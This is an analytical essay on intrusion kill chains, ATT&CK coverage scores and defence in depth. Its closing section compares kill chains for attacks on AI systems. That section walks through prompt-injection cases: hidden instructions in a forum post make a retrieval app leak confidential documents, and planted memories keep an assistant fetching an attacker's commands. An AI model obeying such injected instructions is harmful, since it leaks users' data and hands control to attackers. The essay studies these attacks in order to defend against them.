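Defences for language models can also fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers of protection against jailbreaks. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of layers that could be measured, largely because some attacks were harder to stop than others.

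*SAGE* (2026), a paper on safeguards for generative AI, shows that if one event could defeat every layer of defense at once, adding layers can't guarantee a failure rate below the probability of that event. For example, if the event might happen 5% of the time, no number of layers can guarantee a rate below 5%.

The Lockheed method may itself cause defences at several stages to fail together. If analysts set them all to look for one group's indicators, a new group with new tools could get past all of them. General measures such as patching reduce this risk because they don't depend on recognising the group.

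### Why repetition is a liability

The formula covers one attempt. Intruders reuse parts of their attacks to save money, but Hutchins and colleagues argue that this reuse helps the defender over a series of attempts, because each attempt, even a failed one, gives the defender more parts to recognise. Eventually the intruder has to replace something at every stage to be sure of getting through.

In the formula, the blocking probabilities rise between attempts as the defender learns. If studying the first attempt raises each of them from 30% to 50%, and failures are independent, the next attempt succeeds about 0.8% of the time instead of 8.2%. If the defender learns nothing, each retry still has an 8.2% chance of success. The kill chain therefore allows for repeated attempts, as long as the defender learns faster than the intruder adapts.

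The paper offers thin evidence for the economic part of this argument. It leaves the modelling of intruders' costs and benefits to future research, and suggests intruders may repeat themselves out of convenience, personal preference or ignorance. The March 2009 group used a new zero-day exploit but kept an old IP address, which was probably much cheaper to replace, so the reuse looks more like carelessness than economy. This matters because an intruder who can't afford new tools will stay predictable, while a careless one can improve as soon as they realise someone is watching.

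### What the method assumes

All this works only if intruders need every stage. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain*, the company's current page on the model, still describes the stages as steps that adversaries "must complete". This is plausible for many intrusions because the stages are defined broadly. Exploitation, for example, includes fooling a user. But blocking a stage does nothing if the intruder can skip it. If intruders can skip one of the seven stages, and defenders block 30% of the attempts that reach each of the other six, 11.8% get through.

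*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that attackers may take an inessential step just to improve their chances. Blocking that step makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't stop it.

The strict order of the stages matters less to the method. In an earlier SANS post that described six stages, Cloppert wrote that some could happen in parallel and that the early ones could change places. He cared more about how far the intruder had got, because that determined the damage and what there was to investigate.

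The method also assumes that each stage leaves traces the defender can observe. Weaponisation happens out of sight, so analysts have to infer it from the file that arrives. Reconnaissance often looks like ordinary browsing, and Cloppert says there were "precious few cases" in which his team could confidently connect it to a later delivery.

Collecting even visible traces takes a lot of storage and processing. *When Failure Is Not an Option* (Pietras, 2015), a presentation by a Lockheed Martin vice president, reports that the company handles 30 million emails and 1.75 billion sensor events a day and has about 200 terabytes of storage for captured network traffic. Few organisations could reconstruct an intrusion from that many records.

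Changing an indicator must also be hard for the attacker, or at least slower than the defender's response. The difficulty varies a lot between indicators. A small edit to a malicious program changes its hash, but a group may need months to develop a new way of working. The method therefore works best when analysts can find habits or tools that the intruder would struggle to replace, and not just addresses and hashes, which help least.

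The last assumption is that a person directs the intrusion. Lockheed Martin defines a threat as a person or people with intent, opportunity and capability. Richard Bejtlich of Mandiant, in a definition USENIX published, says persistent intruders have a formal mission and receive directives. Cloppert defends profiling by arguing that nobody behaves completely at random or has unlimited resources. He had seen groups respond so promptly that they seemed to work in shifts.

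A defender can also take advantage of an attack's reliance on a human operator. The backdoors in the 2011 paper mostly wait for the operator's instructions, so cutting the connection at the sixth stage can prevent the theft at the seventh. There may be no such connection if the malicious instructions arrive complete and the compromised system can carry them out by itself.

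## Security critics of the chain and the behaviour matrices they prefer

Much of the published criticism of the kill chain comes from people who sell security products, and they tend to repeat each other. JaredSec (2017), a practitioner's blog, dismissed a new magazine article criticising the model as mostly a rehash of one from 2014. Conference slides by Malone (2016), *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, quote the same 2014 article and two other critics of the "legacy" model. A long list of critics can therefore contain only a few original arguments. Some of these are good, and the 2011 paper answers only part of them.

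### Stages the defender can't see

Laliberte (2016), in *A Twist On The Cyber Kill Chain*, leaves out weaponisation because it happens on the attacker's own computers, where a defender can't do anything about it. Laliberte, an analyst at the firewall maker WatchGuard, also adds a stage for lateral movement, because intruders usually break into the weakest machine first and then work towards the one they want. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, goes further and says security staff can't directly influence reconnaissance, weaponisation or delivery.

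He is wrong about delivery, because a malicious email has to reach the victim's mail system, where Lockheed's analysts stopped the third email of March 2009. The critics are right that nobody can block weaponisation as it happens. But the finished file carries traces of how the attacker made it, such as the encryption method that recurred in the March 2009 emails. The stage therefore helps defenders record an attacker's habits, though it is of little use for deciding where to put defences.

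Laliberte keeps the reconnaissance stage, although it is hardly easier for defenders to see. In his example, attackers who use infected advertisements look for busy websites that don't check the ads they run. For this stage, he advises keeping a small digital footprint. That may help someone an attacker has singled out, but it won't do much against attackers who want any visitor to a popular site.

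### Too much perimeter, too much malware

Engel's main complaint is that six of the chain's seven stages concern getting in, which takes relatively little time. Only the seventh covers what the intruder does afterwards, which can take months and thousands of small steps. He also says that the model is about malware, so it overlooks insiders, attackers who trick people, and intruders who simply log in remotely. He concludes that too much attention to the chain harms security by reinforcing an old habit of guarding the edge of the network.

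Engel writes that anyone who must use the kill chain should concentrate on its seventh stage and install software that detects changes in how users and computers behave. He founded LightCyber, a company that specialised in this kind of analysis.

His account of where intruders spend their time agrees with Mandiant's, in which five of the seven steps come after the break-in. But the 2011 paper already answers part of the complaint. It counts fooling a user as exploitation, and its table of defences includes audit logs and decoy systems for the last stage. Hutchins and colleagues also expected unknown exploits to get past some defences, so they didn't rely on perfect prevention.

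Timothy Liu, the technology chief of the security company Hillstone Networks, makes a weaker version of the complaint in an article for the professional association ISACA. He writes that the model leaves out what attackers do on individual machines. But the 2011 table includes patches, memory protection and anti-virus software, which all work on individual machines.

The point about proportion still holds despite these replies. A team that spread its effort evenly over the seven stages would give one-seventh of it to the part of the attack that lasts longest. Muller argues more generally that the kill chain shapes both what security staff do and what they regard as a threat. However, Engel does not compare companies that use the chain with companies that don't, so the harm he describes is a plausible guess.

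Sellers of security software now present such objections as common knowledge. Microsoft lists insiders and attacks without malware among the usual criticisms. CrowdStrike's *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?*, by one of the company's product marketing managers, adds stolen logins and attacks on websites, and gives the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax as an example. JaredSec replies that monitoring software on Equifax's web server could have detected the intrusion much sooner, because the pages involved probably changed rarely. That is a reasonable argument for looking for several places to catch an attacker, but it doesn't show that the attack had to pass through all seven stages.

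### Employees who break no rules

The objection about insiders has a better source in Patrick Reidy, a former chief information security officer of the FBI, who raised it at the Black Hat security conference in 2013. In his slides, *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, he calls the intrusion kill chain "excellent for attacks" but says it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". He had no product to promote, and told his audience to question vendors' claims.

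An employee who steals files doesn't need to break in. Reidy says firewalls and intrusion detection don't work in such cases because "no rules are being broken". Only about 5% of the 65 espionage cases he reviewed involved people who had joined with bad intentions. The rest developed them after they were hired, when the kill chain's early defences had nothing to detect.

Reidy kept the idea of a chain but changed its stages. His chain starts with recruitment or a personal tipping point, followed by searching for data, collecting it and getting it out. He also lists ways of hiding, such as renaming files or transferring them at odd hours. The 2011 paper was about outside groups with long campaigns, so he objects to using it on a threat it wasn't written for.

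Reidy also recommended behavioural analysis, which gives Engel's advice some independent support, but his figures show that it is hard to do. His team compared the 65 espionage cases and over 200 other problem employees with the rest of the FBI's users. The average amounts of data leaving by five routes did not differ meaningfully between the groups. When the team instead compared each person with their own normal behaviour, 21% of the problem group had unusual volumes more than once in 90 days, against 12% of everyone else.

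That difference is too small to identify a spy. In an organisation with 10,000 employees, 50 of whom are stealing data, a test with the same percentages would flag about 10 of the thieves and about 1,190 innocent people. Fewer than one flagged employee in a hundred would be a thief. Reidy preferred deterrence to detection. According to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), he thought the most valuable information, such as who was facing discipline or dismissal, came from the personnel department.

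Malone's slides also quote a broader claim by Matt Devost, that "every cyber attacker is a potential insider". Reidy would disagree, since he says that an outside group doesn't become an insider threat by stealing someone's login. The distinction matters for detection. A firewall may treat an intruder with a stolen login as an employee, but personnel records won't reveal the intruder, because the real employee has done nothing unusual.

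### A catalogue with no required order

MITRE built its alternative, ATT&CK, on the assumption Engel wanted defenders to make, that someone has already got in. The design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) traces it to a research project that began in 2010. MITRE used part of its own corporate network as a laboratory, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. To measure their performance, the teams needed a shared list of what real intruders do.

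MITRE made the first version of ATT&CK in 2013, for Windows networks, and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. A tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose, such as keeping access or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has procedures below it, which are the specific ways particular groups have carried it out.

Scheduling a task on the victim's computer, for instance, is a technique that ATT&CK lists under both persistence and privilege escalation. It serves persistence if the task restarts the intruder's program every morning, and privilege escalation if the task runs with more rights than the intruder had. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as "tags" on a technique. The columns of the published matrix run roughly from reconnaissance to damage, but an attack doesn't have to include every column or follow their order.

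The techniques come mostly from public reports of real incidents, which excludes attacks that are possible in theory but too difficult or pointless to bother with. MITRE also accepts some unpublished evidence, and methods that professional testers have shown to work, since intruders often copy those. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that most discovered incidents never become public. The catalogue therefore records what someone noticed, investigated and was willing to report, and a technique's absence is weak evidence that nobody uses it. MITRE maintains a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

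MITRE adds to the catalogue when attacks change. Until 2019 its tactics led up to the theft of information, because the early versions concentrated on spies. MITRE then added a tactic called impact to cover ransomware, destroyed disks and altered financial records. The kill chain didn't need a new stage for these attacks because its "actions on objectives" stage already covers almost anything, but a stage that broad gives defenders few clues about what to look for.

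Strom and colleagues consider the kill chain useful for understanding an attacker's general process, but too abstract to connect individual actions with the data and defences that might reveal or stop them. Lists of software flaws are detailed but contain little about why an attacker would use those flaws. ATT&CK is meant to provide a level of detail between the two.

A behaviour matrix is less suited to the detective work that Lockheed's analysts did, which relied on unusual details. An entry recording that an intruder "sent a malicious attachment" would fit thousands of unrelated attacks. Many groups use the same techniques, so Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a group from its techniques alone.

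### The Target theft in both models

The 2013 theft from Target shows what each model records. The table uses the stages as Hutchins and colleagues define them, not the Senate staff's slightly different arrangement.

| What happened | Intrusion kill chain | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The thieves may have found the contractor Fazio through Target's web pages for suppliers | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
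| Emails carrying malware gave them Fazio's login | Delivery, exploitation and installation, at Fazio | Initial access and credential access, at Fazio |
| They used the login to enter Target's network | No clear stage | Initial access, through a valid account |
| They got from the billing portal to the tills | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement, by an unknown technique |
| Malware copied card data on the tills, and other programs gathered it on Target's servers | Actions on objectives | Collection |
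| The programs sent the data out of the company | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

The thieves entered Target's network with a stolen login, which supports Engel's point about remote access. They needed no exploit or malicious file, so an analyst using the kill chain has to treat the most important moment of the attack as a gap between stages or start a second chain there. ATT&CK, by contrast, has an entry for the use of valid accounts.

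ATT&CK also separates three events that the kill chain puts under one heading, including collecting data and exfiltrating it. The original version of ATT&CK treated collection as part of exfiltration, but MITRE later split them because attackers may do them at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. At Target, the thieves had their malware on most of the tills by November 30 and began sending data out on December 2. A defender who found the collected data on a server in between could still have prevented the theft.

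The ATT&CK column, however, doesn't record the order of events. It doesn't show that the thieves needed Fazio's login before they could reach Target, or that they tested their malware on a few tills before installing it on the rest. An investigator would want to know the first to trace the break-in, and the second because the test gave Target two weeks to catch them. Neither model has a place for the alerts that Target's security team ignored.

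### When attackers skip stages

Laliberte, Engel and Reidy mostly want different stages. A more serious objection is that attackers don't need every stage. CrowdStrike writes that attackers commonly skip or combine steps, especially in the first half of the chain, and ISACA's article makes the same point. Neither gives figures, though ISACA's article cites a magazine for the claim.

The 2011 paper offers no good answer to this objection, because its method assumes that intruders need every stage. JaredSec defends the model by treating its stages as actions an attacker "may, or may not, take", but this gives up that assumption, which is what made the model attractive.

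The best evidence comes from *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a Leiden University master's thesis by Paul Pols, a security specialist who helped lead a team of ethical hackers at the Dutch company Fox-IT. Pols studied attacks by Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russia. According to a summary reposted by CISO2CISO, his case studies "falsify a crucial assumption" of traditional kill chains, that attackers must succeed at each phase of a fixed sequence. The attackers could bypass phases and so avoid the defences tied to them.

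One good counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that attackers must follow the seven stages in order, and Pols's cases provide it. They don't show how often attackers skip stages, because they are built around one capable group, and ordinary criminals may follow a routine more closely or prepare less. The most useful evidence would be the share of intrusions in a large, varied sample that followed the seven stages in order, but nobody seems to have published it.

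When Ferazza (2022) set out to compare the main models of intrusion for *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model*, he found almost no academic work that did so. He notes that security companies publish plenty of research on attacks but don't explain which models they used or how those models helped.

### Eighteen phases as a compromise

In 2017 Pols responded to his own finding with a longer chain, the Unified Kill Chain. It combines Lockheed Martin's stages with ATT&CK's tactics in an ordered list of 18 phases, which begins with reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, social engineering, exploitation and persistence. In Lockheed Martin's 2011 paper, weaponisation meant packing an exploit into a file. Pols's chain also uses it for setting up the infrastructure for an attack.

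The added phases answer several critics' objections. Tricking people is now a separate phase from exploiting software flaws. Pivoting, which means using a compromised machine to reach others that the attacker can't reach directly, also gets its own phase. CISO2CISO's summary highlights pivoting because it can create choke points. If the only route to a valuable database runs through one server, a defender who guards that server can block many different attacks, whatever happened in the earlier phases.

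The fact that many attack routes share a step is a better reason to defend it than its position in a standard list of stages. At Target, every route the thieves might have taken to the tills had to start on the corporate network. Strictly separating the tills from that network would have mattered whether the thieves arrived through a contractor, an infected email or a dishonest employee.

It is a little inconsistent to reject a fixed sequence and then publish a longer one. The order describes how an attack usually develops and helps an analyst arrange evidence, but it would be a mistake to treat the 18 phases as 18 obstacles in the attacker's way. If an attacker needed all 18, and defences at each independently blocked 30% of attempts, about 0.16% of attempts would succeed. If the attacker needed only eight, about 5.8% would succeed, roughly 35 times as many. Adding phases makes the model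 more complete, but it doesn't make a network safer unless attackers need those phases.

Other critics have abandoned the linear model. Tom Kellermann, then security chief at the software company Carbon Black, proposed describing attacks as a loop, according to PCrisk's *Cognitive Attack Loop*. Ferazza, by contrast, sees the existing models as complementary because they have different purposes, with the kill chain meant to make a defender more resilient and ATT&CK meant as a shared reference work. The CyberWire similarly compares several leading security models to parts of one elephant.

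### When coverage becomes a score

A large matrix of techniques encourages people to count how many they have covered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fixating on the Kill Chain Model is Misleading* recommended ATT&CK partly because its growing matrix, which then had 133 techniques, would let security chiefs "match the tool to the intrusion". Companies have since gone further and judged products by their "coverage", the share of techniques they can detect.

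Strom and colleagues at MITRE warn that complete coverage is unrealistic and that the ATT&CK catalogue isn't a checklist. One of their examples is a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. It belongs in ATT&CK because intruders run it to find out where they are on a network, but technicians also run it all the time to fix faulty connections. An alert for every use would give the security team more alerts than it could handle. A vendor could also mark the technique as covered when its product detects only this command and misses other ways of getting the same information.

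In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) tested how much the scores mean. They examined the detection rules of three commercial products, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. Each rule describes suspicious activity on a computer, and the company that writes the rule labels it with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The study used a version of ATT&CK with 191 techniques.

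The three products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, had rules for 48% to 55% of the techniques. Those figures included many rules that Splunk and Elastic themselves rated as low or medium risk, and busy analysts may never look at the alerts from such rules. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the high-risk rules, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic. A technique counted as covered even if it had only one rule, as roughly a tenth of all the techniques did in each product. Carbon Black had 142 rules for its most popular technique.

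There were 53 techniques that none of the three products covered, most for good reason. For 21 of them, the suggested detection method was ineffective, usually because it would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 targeted systems other than the computers that the products monitor. A company that insisted on full coverage could therefore end up with worse alerts.

The gaps also raise Laliberte's objection again. Together, the three products had rules for four of ATT&CK's ten reconnaissance techniques and two of its seven techniques for preparing an attack's resources. Dividing the early stages into finer categories hasn't made them easier to see from inside the victim's network.

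Virkud and colleagues then checked whether the labels were consistent. They found 37 threats, such as specific malware or hacking groups, that appeared by name in the rules of at least two of the products. The companies often labelled the same threat differently, and both labels could be reasonable. An analyst might therefore reach different conclusions about an attack depending on which product detected it. The Senate staff had a similar problem when they put Target's alerts at more than one stage of the kill chain, so replacing seven stages with 191 techniques hasn't removed the need for judgement.

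Virkud and colleagues studied the products' rules and didn't run attacks against them, so their finding is about the score. The products may have been better or worse at catching real attacks than these numbers suggest. In a 2020 survey they cite, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked, so a misleading score can affect what many organisations buy.

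Even a perfect coverage score wouldn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. ATT&CK's entry for a technique lists the systems it works on, the permissions it needs, the groups that have used it and the ways to detect or prevent it, but not how often attackers try it or how often it works. A defender therefore can't use a row of the matrix in even a rough calculation of the kind the kill chain suggests.

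### Putting the sequence back

ATT&CK's profiles of hacking groups list the techniques each group has used, but not their order or which techniques made others possible. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to add this information with Attack Flow, a format for diagramming how the techniques in a particular attack connect. The diagram can branch, and it can show whether a step depended on all of the steps leading into it or on any one of them.

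The effect of blocking a step depends on whether the intruder needs all the steps or any one of them. Suppose an intruder needs both a stolen password and a way round the second identity check, and the defender has an independent 30% chance of blocking each. The intruder succeeds 49% of the time, and blocking either step completely ends the attack. If a stolen password and a software flaw are instead alternative ways in, with the same chance of blocking each, the intruder succeeds 91% of the time, and blocking one completely still leaves a 70% chance through the other. A list of techniques looks the same in both cases. A seven-stage chain handles the first case well, but in the second it combines the alternatives into one stage, which can make a single block look more effective than it is.

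A diagram of one past attack shows the route the intruder took, and perhaps some that failed, but not all the routes that were available. Neither a diagram nor any other format can show steps that investigators don't know about, such as how the intruder at Target got from the billing portal to the tills.

The comparison between intrusions and scientific mechanisms on Bentham's Gaze comes from *Thinking about intrusion kill chains as mechanisms*, a 2017 article by Jonathan Spring and Eric Hatleback in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. It suggests a way to keep the useful part of the kill chain without its strict order. Spring and Illari give a common definition of a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions produce the thing to be explained.

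This definition does not require the parts to form a line. The heart, for example, is a mechanism that works in a cycle. An investigator who thinks in these terms can discard or rearrange the seven stages as the evidence comes in, without concluding that the attack was abnormal.

Mechanisms also nest inside one another. According to the Bentham's Gaze post, a campaign consists of attacks, an attack consists of steps, and each step has its own mechanism. On this view, the kill chain and ATT&CK describe different levels of the same intrusion.

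Spring and Hatleback's proposal does not predict how many attacks a given defence will stop. That number depends on the system under attack, above all on whether the attacker has another way to do what the blocked part of the attack would have done.

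## Kill chains written for AI systems

Between September 2025 and July 2026, four groups published kill chains for attacks on AI systems, and one of the groups published two versions. No two of the five versions have the same stages. Some differences are only in wording, but others are about what an attacker has to do and in what order.

### Five chains and a matrix

The earliest of these kill chains is in NVIDIA's blog post *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*. The attacker studies the system (recon), puts malicious input where the model will read it (poison), takes control of the model's output (hijack), keeps that control (persist) and causes harm (impact). For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop (iterate/pivot) in which the attacker uses the hijacked agent to poison more data sources, changes its goals or has it fetch new commands. This loop restores the attacker's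 feedback, which Lockheed Martin's analysts had left out of their model.

NVIDIA's worked example is an application that answers questions from a store of documents. The attacker learns that the store takes in posts from a public forum, and writes a post with hidden instructions. When another user asks about the same subject, the application retrieves the post together with confidential documents. The model follows the instructions and puts the confidential text into its answer in a form that makes the user's browser send it to the attacker. NVIDIA calls persistence "automatic" here, because the post stays in the store. But the chain puts persistence after the hijack, and the post was in the store before the model read it. The example also doesn't use the loop, because the application always carries out the same steps.

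In January 2026, Schneier and colleagues proposed a five-stage kill chain for promptware, their name for prompts that behave like malware. The attacker gets instructions into the model's context, overcomes its refusals, makes the instructions persist, spreads them and does the harm. By February they had expanded the chain to seven stages by adding reconnaissance and separating command and control from persistence.

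The next chain comes from a study of one product, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, handle files and use messaging apps on its owner's behalf. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted the 470 security advisories (reports of flaws) filed against it between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Their chain takes five stages from ATT&CK and adds one called "context manipulation", in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true so that the model itself makes the harmful tool calls.

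They say traditional intrusion frameworks have no equivalent of this stage. That is slightly overstated, since Lockheed Martin's analysts counted fooling a user as exploitation, and a clerk who pays a forged invoice also misuses legitimate access because of a false belief. But the stage does identify a real difficulty, because a control that checks the agent's commands receives an ordinary tool call that doesn't reveal the deception.

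Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the agent's context window, while 121 concerned the gateway that connects OpenClaw's components and 119 concerned the links to messaging apps. Context manipulation may be more common than its count suggests, because people usually file advisories about flaws a developer can fix, and a model's tendency to follow injected instructions isn't one of them. Still, the counts show that an agent can have many ordinary software flaws, which a defender could neglect when using a chain that concentrates on the model.

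*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) presents the most recent chain and uses its six stages as the basis for software that monitors an agent's tool calls.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, is a behaviour matrix, but it covers much of what kill chains for AI systems cover. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics.

| Model | Stages, in the published order | Place of reconnaissance | Optional or repeated steps |
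|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, September 2025 | Recon, poison, hijack, persist, impact | First | Iterate/pivot loop, for agents |
| Schneier and colleagues, January 2026 | Initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement, actions on objective | Absent | No jailbreak needed if the model would comply anyway |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2026 | Initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, actions on objective | Third | Reconnaissance and command and control are optional, and attackers may skip others |
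| Suwansathit and colleagues, April 2026 | Initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation, impact | Absent | No stage marked as optional |
| Narayan and colleagues, July 2026 | Reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration | First | Attackers sometimes repeat earlier behaviour |
| MITRE, July 2026 release | 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact | First, with "discovery" tenth | One technique can serve several tactics |

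All five chains include getting malicious input to the model and causing harm at the end, but they have little else in common. Persistence is a stage in three of them, and only the February promptware chain has a separate stage for command and control.

The order of the columns in ATLAS doesn't follow the course of an attack. "AI attack staging", which covers preparations such as crafting malicious data, is the thirteenth column, after lateral movement and collection. MITRE lists prompt injection under execution, whereas Schneier and colleagues treat it as initial access. Jailbreaking comes under two tactics, privilege escalation and defence evasion.

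A matrix is easier to extend than a chain because a new column doesn't change what the others mean. According to the dates in the catalogue, MITRE created the command and control tactic in April 2024 and the lateral movement tactic in October 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with banks, security companies and other firms added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

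### Who does the reconnaissance

Reconnaissance varies in position more than any other stage. NVIDIA puts it first, when attackers probe a system to see how it responds. In the seven-stage promptware chain it comes third, after the malicious prompt has entered the model's context and got past any refusal. The prompt itself then gets the model to reveal which files, tools and stored memories are available. Schneier and colleagues give the example of an attacker who puts a prompt on a compromised website and can't know in advance which application will read it.

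Schneier and colleagues say this stage is optional, because in many promptware attacks the attacker has a particular application in mind and decides the steps while writing the prompt. They describe two attacks in detail for Lawfare, one through a calendar invitation and one through email, and neither included this stage.

Narayan and colleagues present their chain as an extension of the promptware chain, but they put reconnaissance back at the beginning. They follow it with "trust building", a series of ordinary requests meant to make later ones look normal.

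MITRE's ATLAS avoids most of this disagreement by treating the two activities as separate tactics. Reconnaissance is gathering information to plan an attack, and discovery is exploring the system from inside.

Attackers can often study a product through their own account, where the eventual victim has no records, while an injected prompt explores through the victim's own agent, which may keep a log. NVIDIA lists four measures against outside probing, such as restricting who can use the system and removing details from error messages. When Schneier and colleagues reviewed defences against promptware, they found none for exploration by an injected prompt. Adopting NVIDIA's four measures therefore does not cover the "reconnaissance" stage of the promptware chain.

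### Thirty-six attacks, counted by stage

To show that their chain describes real attacks, Schneier and colleagues recorded which of its seven stages appeared in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column here is calculated from their counts.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
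| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

No attack had six or seven stages. The paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks with at least four stages, "at least fifteen" in the introduction and "at least twenty-one" in the abstract. Counting the individual cases gives 22, which matches the table above. Fifteen is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

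Schneier and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more of the chain. But most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and only three cases are from 2023. After that, the average number of stages per attack rose from 3.75 to 3.95. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 7 in 12 to 15 in 21. That difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

All 36 attacks included initial access and an action on the objective, but an attack missing either stage would probably not have been listed. The paper also records privilege escalation in 33 attacks, although a few of those entries describe an application retrieving a document automatically, with no obvious refusal to overcome. Persistence appeared in 17 attacks and lateral movement in 11. Every attack with four or more stages included at least one of these two, and none of the shorter attacks included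 either.

Only one attack used the prompt for reconnaissance, and two used prompts for command and control. In October 2024, a researcher stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep fetching new commands from a public web page. In January 2026, another demonstration made Microsoft Copilot fetch new prompts from an attacker's server until the session ended. In some other cases, the attacker used an injected prompt to run code and then installed ordinary malware, which provided its own command channel. Those channels don't count as part of the promptware chain.

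The number of stages is a poor guide to an attack's severity. Schneier and colleagues describe running code on the victim's system as the most severe kind of outcome. Yet two of the attacks that achieved it, one on Anthropic's computer-using Claude and one on the coding agent Devin, have only three stages, because the count excludes what the malware could do afterwards.

The totals also depend on a generous definition of persistence. In nine of the 17 cases, the malicious text stayed in an email, document, message or calendar entry that the application might retrieve again. The same item therefore counts both as the attacker's way in and as persistence. If persistence required something more, such as writing to the agent's memory, five attacks would drop below four stages, reducing the total from 22 to 17.

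### Who chose the cases

Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by security researchers. According to the paper's references, 12 are by Johann Rehberger, who frequently publishes studies of flaws in AI products. Another three are by a group that includes Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the promptware chain. All three reach five stages, and one is the only case with reconnaissance.

Researchers have good reason to publish something new. Two of the 2023 cases showed that a web page could make Bing Chat leak data, so repeating this on a similar chatbot in 2026 would have attracted little attention. Showing that a page's instructions could survive in memory or spread to another agent would have attracted more. Published attacks would probably have become longer even if criminals had not changed their methods.

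Part of the increase probably reflects a change in the products. Assistants gained memories, wider permissions and connections to other applications, so attacks that were impossible in early 2023 became possible. The 36 cases are good evidence of that, since a single working demonstration proves that an attack is possible. They are much weaker evidence of how attackers usually behave. In the clearest case of a real loss, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into handing over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, and that attack had three stages.

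Records of uninvited attackers look very different. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four decoy servers on the internet that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing the models on them. A smaller number were attempts to inject prompts, run cryptocurrency miners or get the supposed model to use tools.

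Reconnaissance is the most common stage in this log, though it appears in only one of the 36 promptware cases. The two results are compatible because the promptware count includes only reconnaissance by a prompt that is already inside the system. The decoys also had no model behind them, so no attack could have reached persistence or lateral movement. They imitated exposed model servers, which attract people looking for free computing power, so the results may not apply to an office assistant that reads email. The total number of requests is also misleading, because one address sent 63,690 of them, more than a fifth.

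A list of attacks would be more useful if it separated what researchers have shown from what attackers have done. MITRE partly does this by labelling each technique in ATLAS as feasible, demonstrated or realised, and Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the matrix by these labels. For example, acquiring public AI artifacts (such as models, data or software) counts as realised, while the narrower technique of acquiring public datasets counts only as demonstrated. Neither these labels nor the entries in ATT&CK show how often a technique works.

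### What is left when stages are optional

Schneier and colleagues accept that attacks often don't follow the stages of their kill chain. They write that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, and they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

This is a reasonable defence of a planning aid, but it gives up most of what made the original kill chain attractive. In addition to its concessions on reconnaissance and command and control, the paper accepts that an attack needs no jailbreak if the model would have carried out the request anyway. It also says that command and control is the only later stage that depends on persistence. Lateral movement was missing from 25 of its 36 cases. That leaves two stages that every attack needs, getting in and doing the harm.

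If each stage had an independent defence that blocked 30% of attempts, about 49% of attacks would get through two necessary stages, compared with about 8% for seven. Defences at optional stages still limit the damage, but they don't stop an attacker who doesn't need those stages.

An attacker can have command and control without persistence in the usual sense, which is survival beyond one session. The attack on Copilot had a command channel, but the attacker's instructions lasted only for that session. Schneier and colleagues count this as persistence because the instructions survived from one response to the next.

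Some stages are still necessary for particular goals. An attacker who wants to read someone's messages for months needs persistence, and a worm needs lateral movement. Blocking persistence would therefore stop the spying, but not a theft completed in one session. So a defender using the chain has to decide which harm to prevent, then work out which steps that harm requires.

The developer Simon Willison, cited by Schneier and colleagues, has proposed three requirements for data theft. The application must take in untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and be able to communicate with the outside. If any of these is missing, the theft fails. Blocking one stage is also supposed to be enough in the kill chain, but Willison's requirements can be met in any order.

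Examining flaws as a sequence can also reveal dangers that are missed when each flaw is rated separately. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws in OpenClaw, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker go from a tool call to running code on the host computer without logging in. They described this path using three of Lockheed Martin's stages: delivery, exploitation, and command and control. They also warned that fixing flaws one component at a time leaves OpenClaw open to other combinations, because each component handles trust separately.

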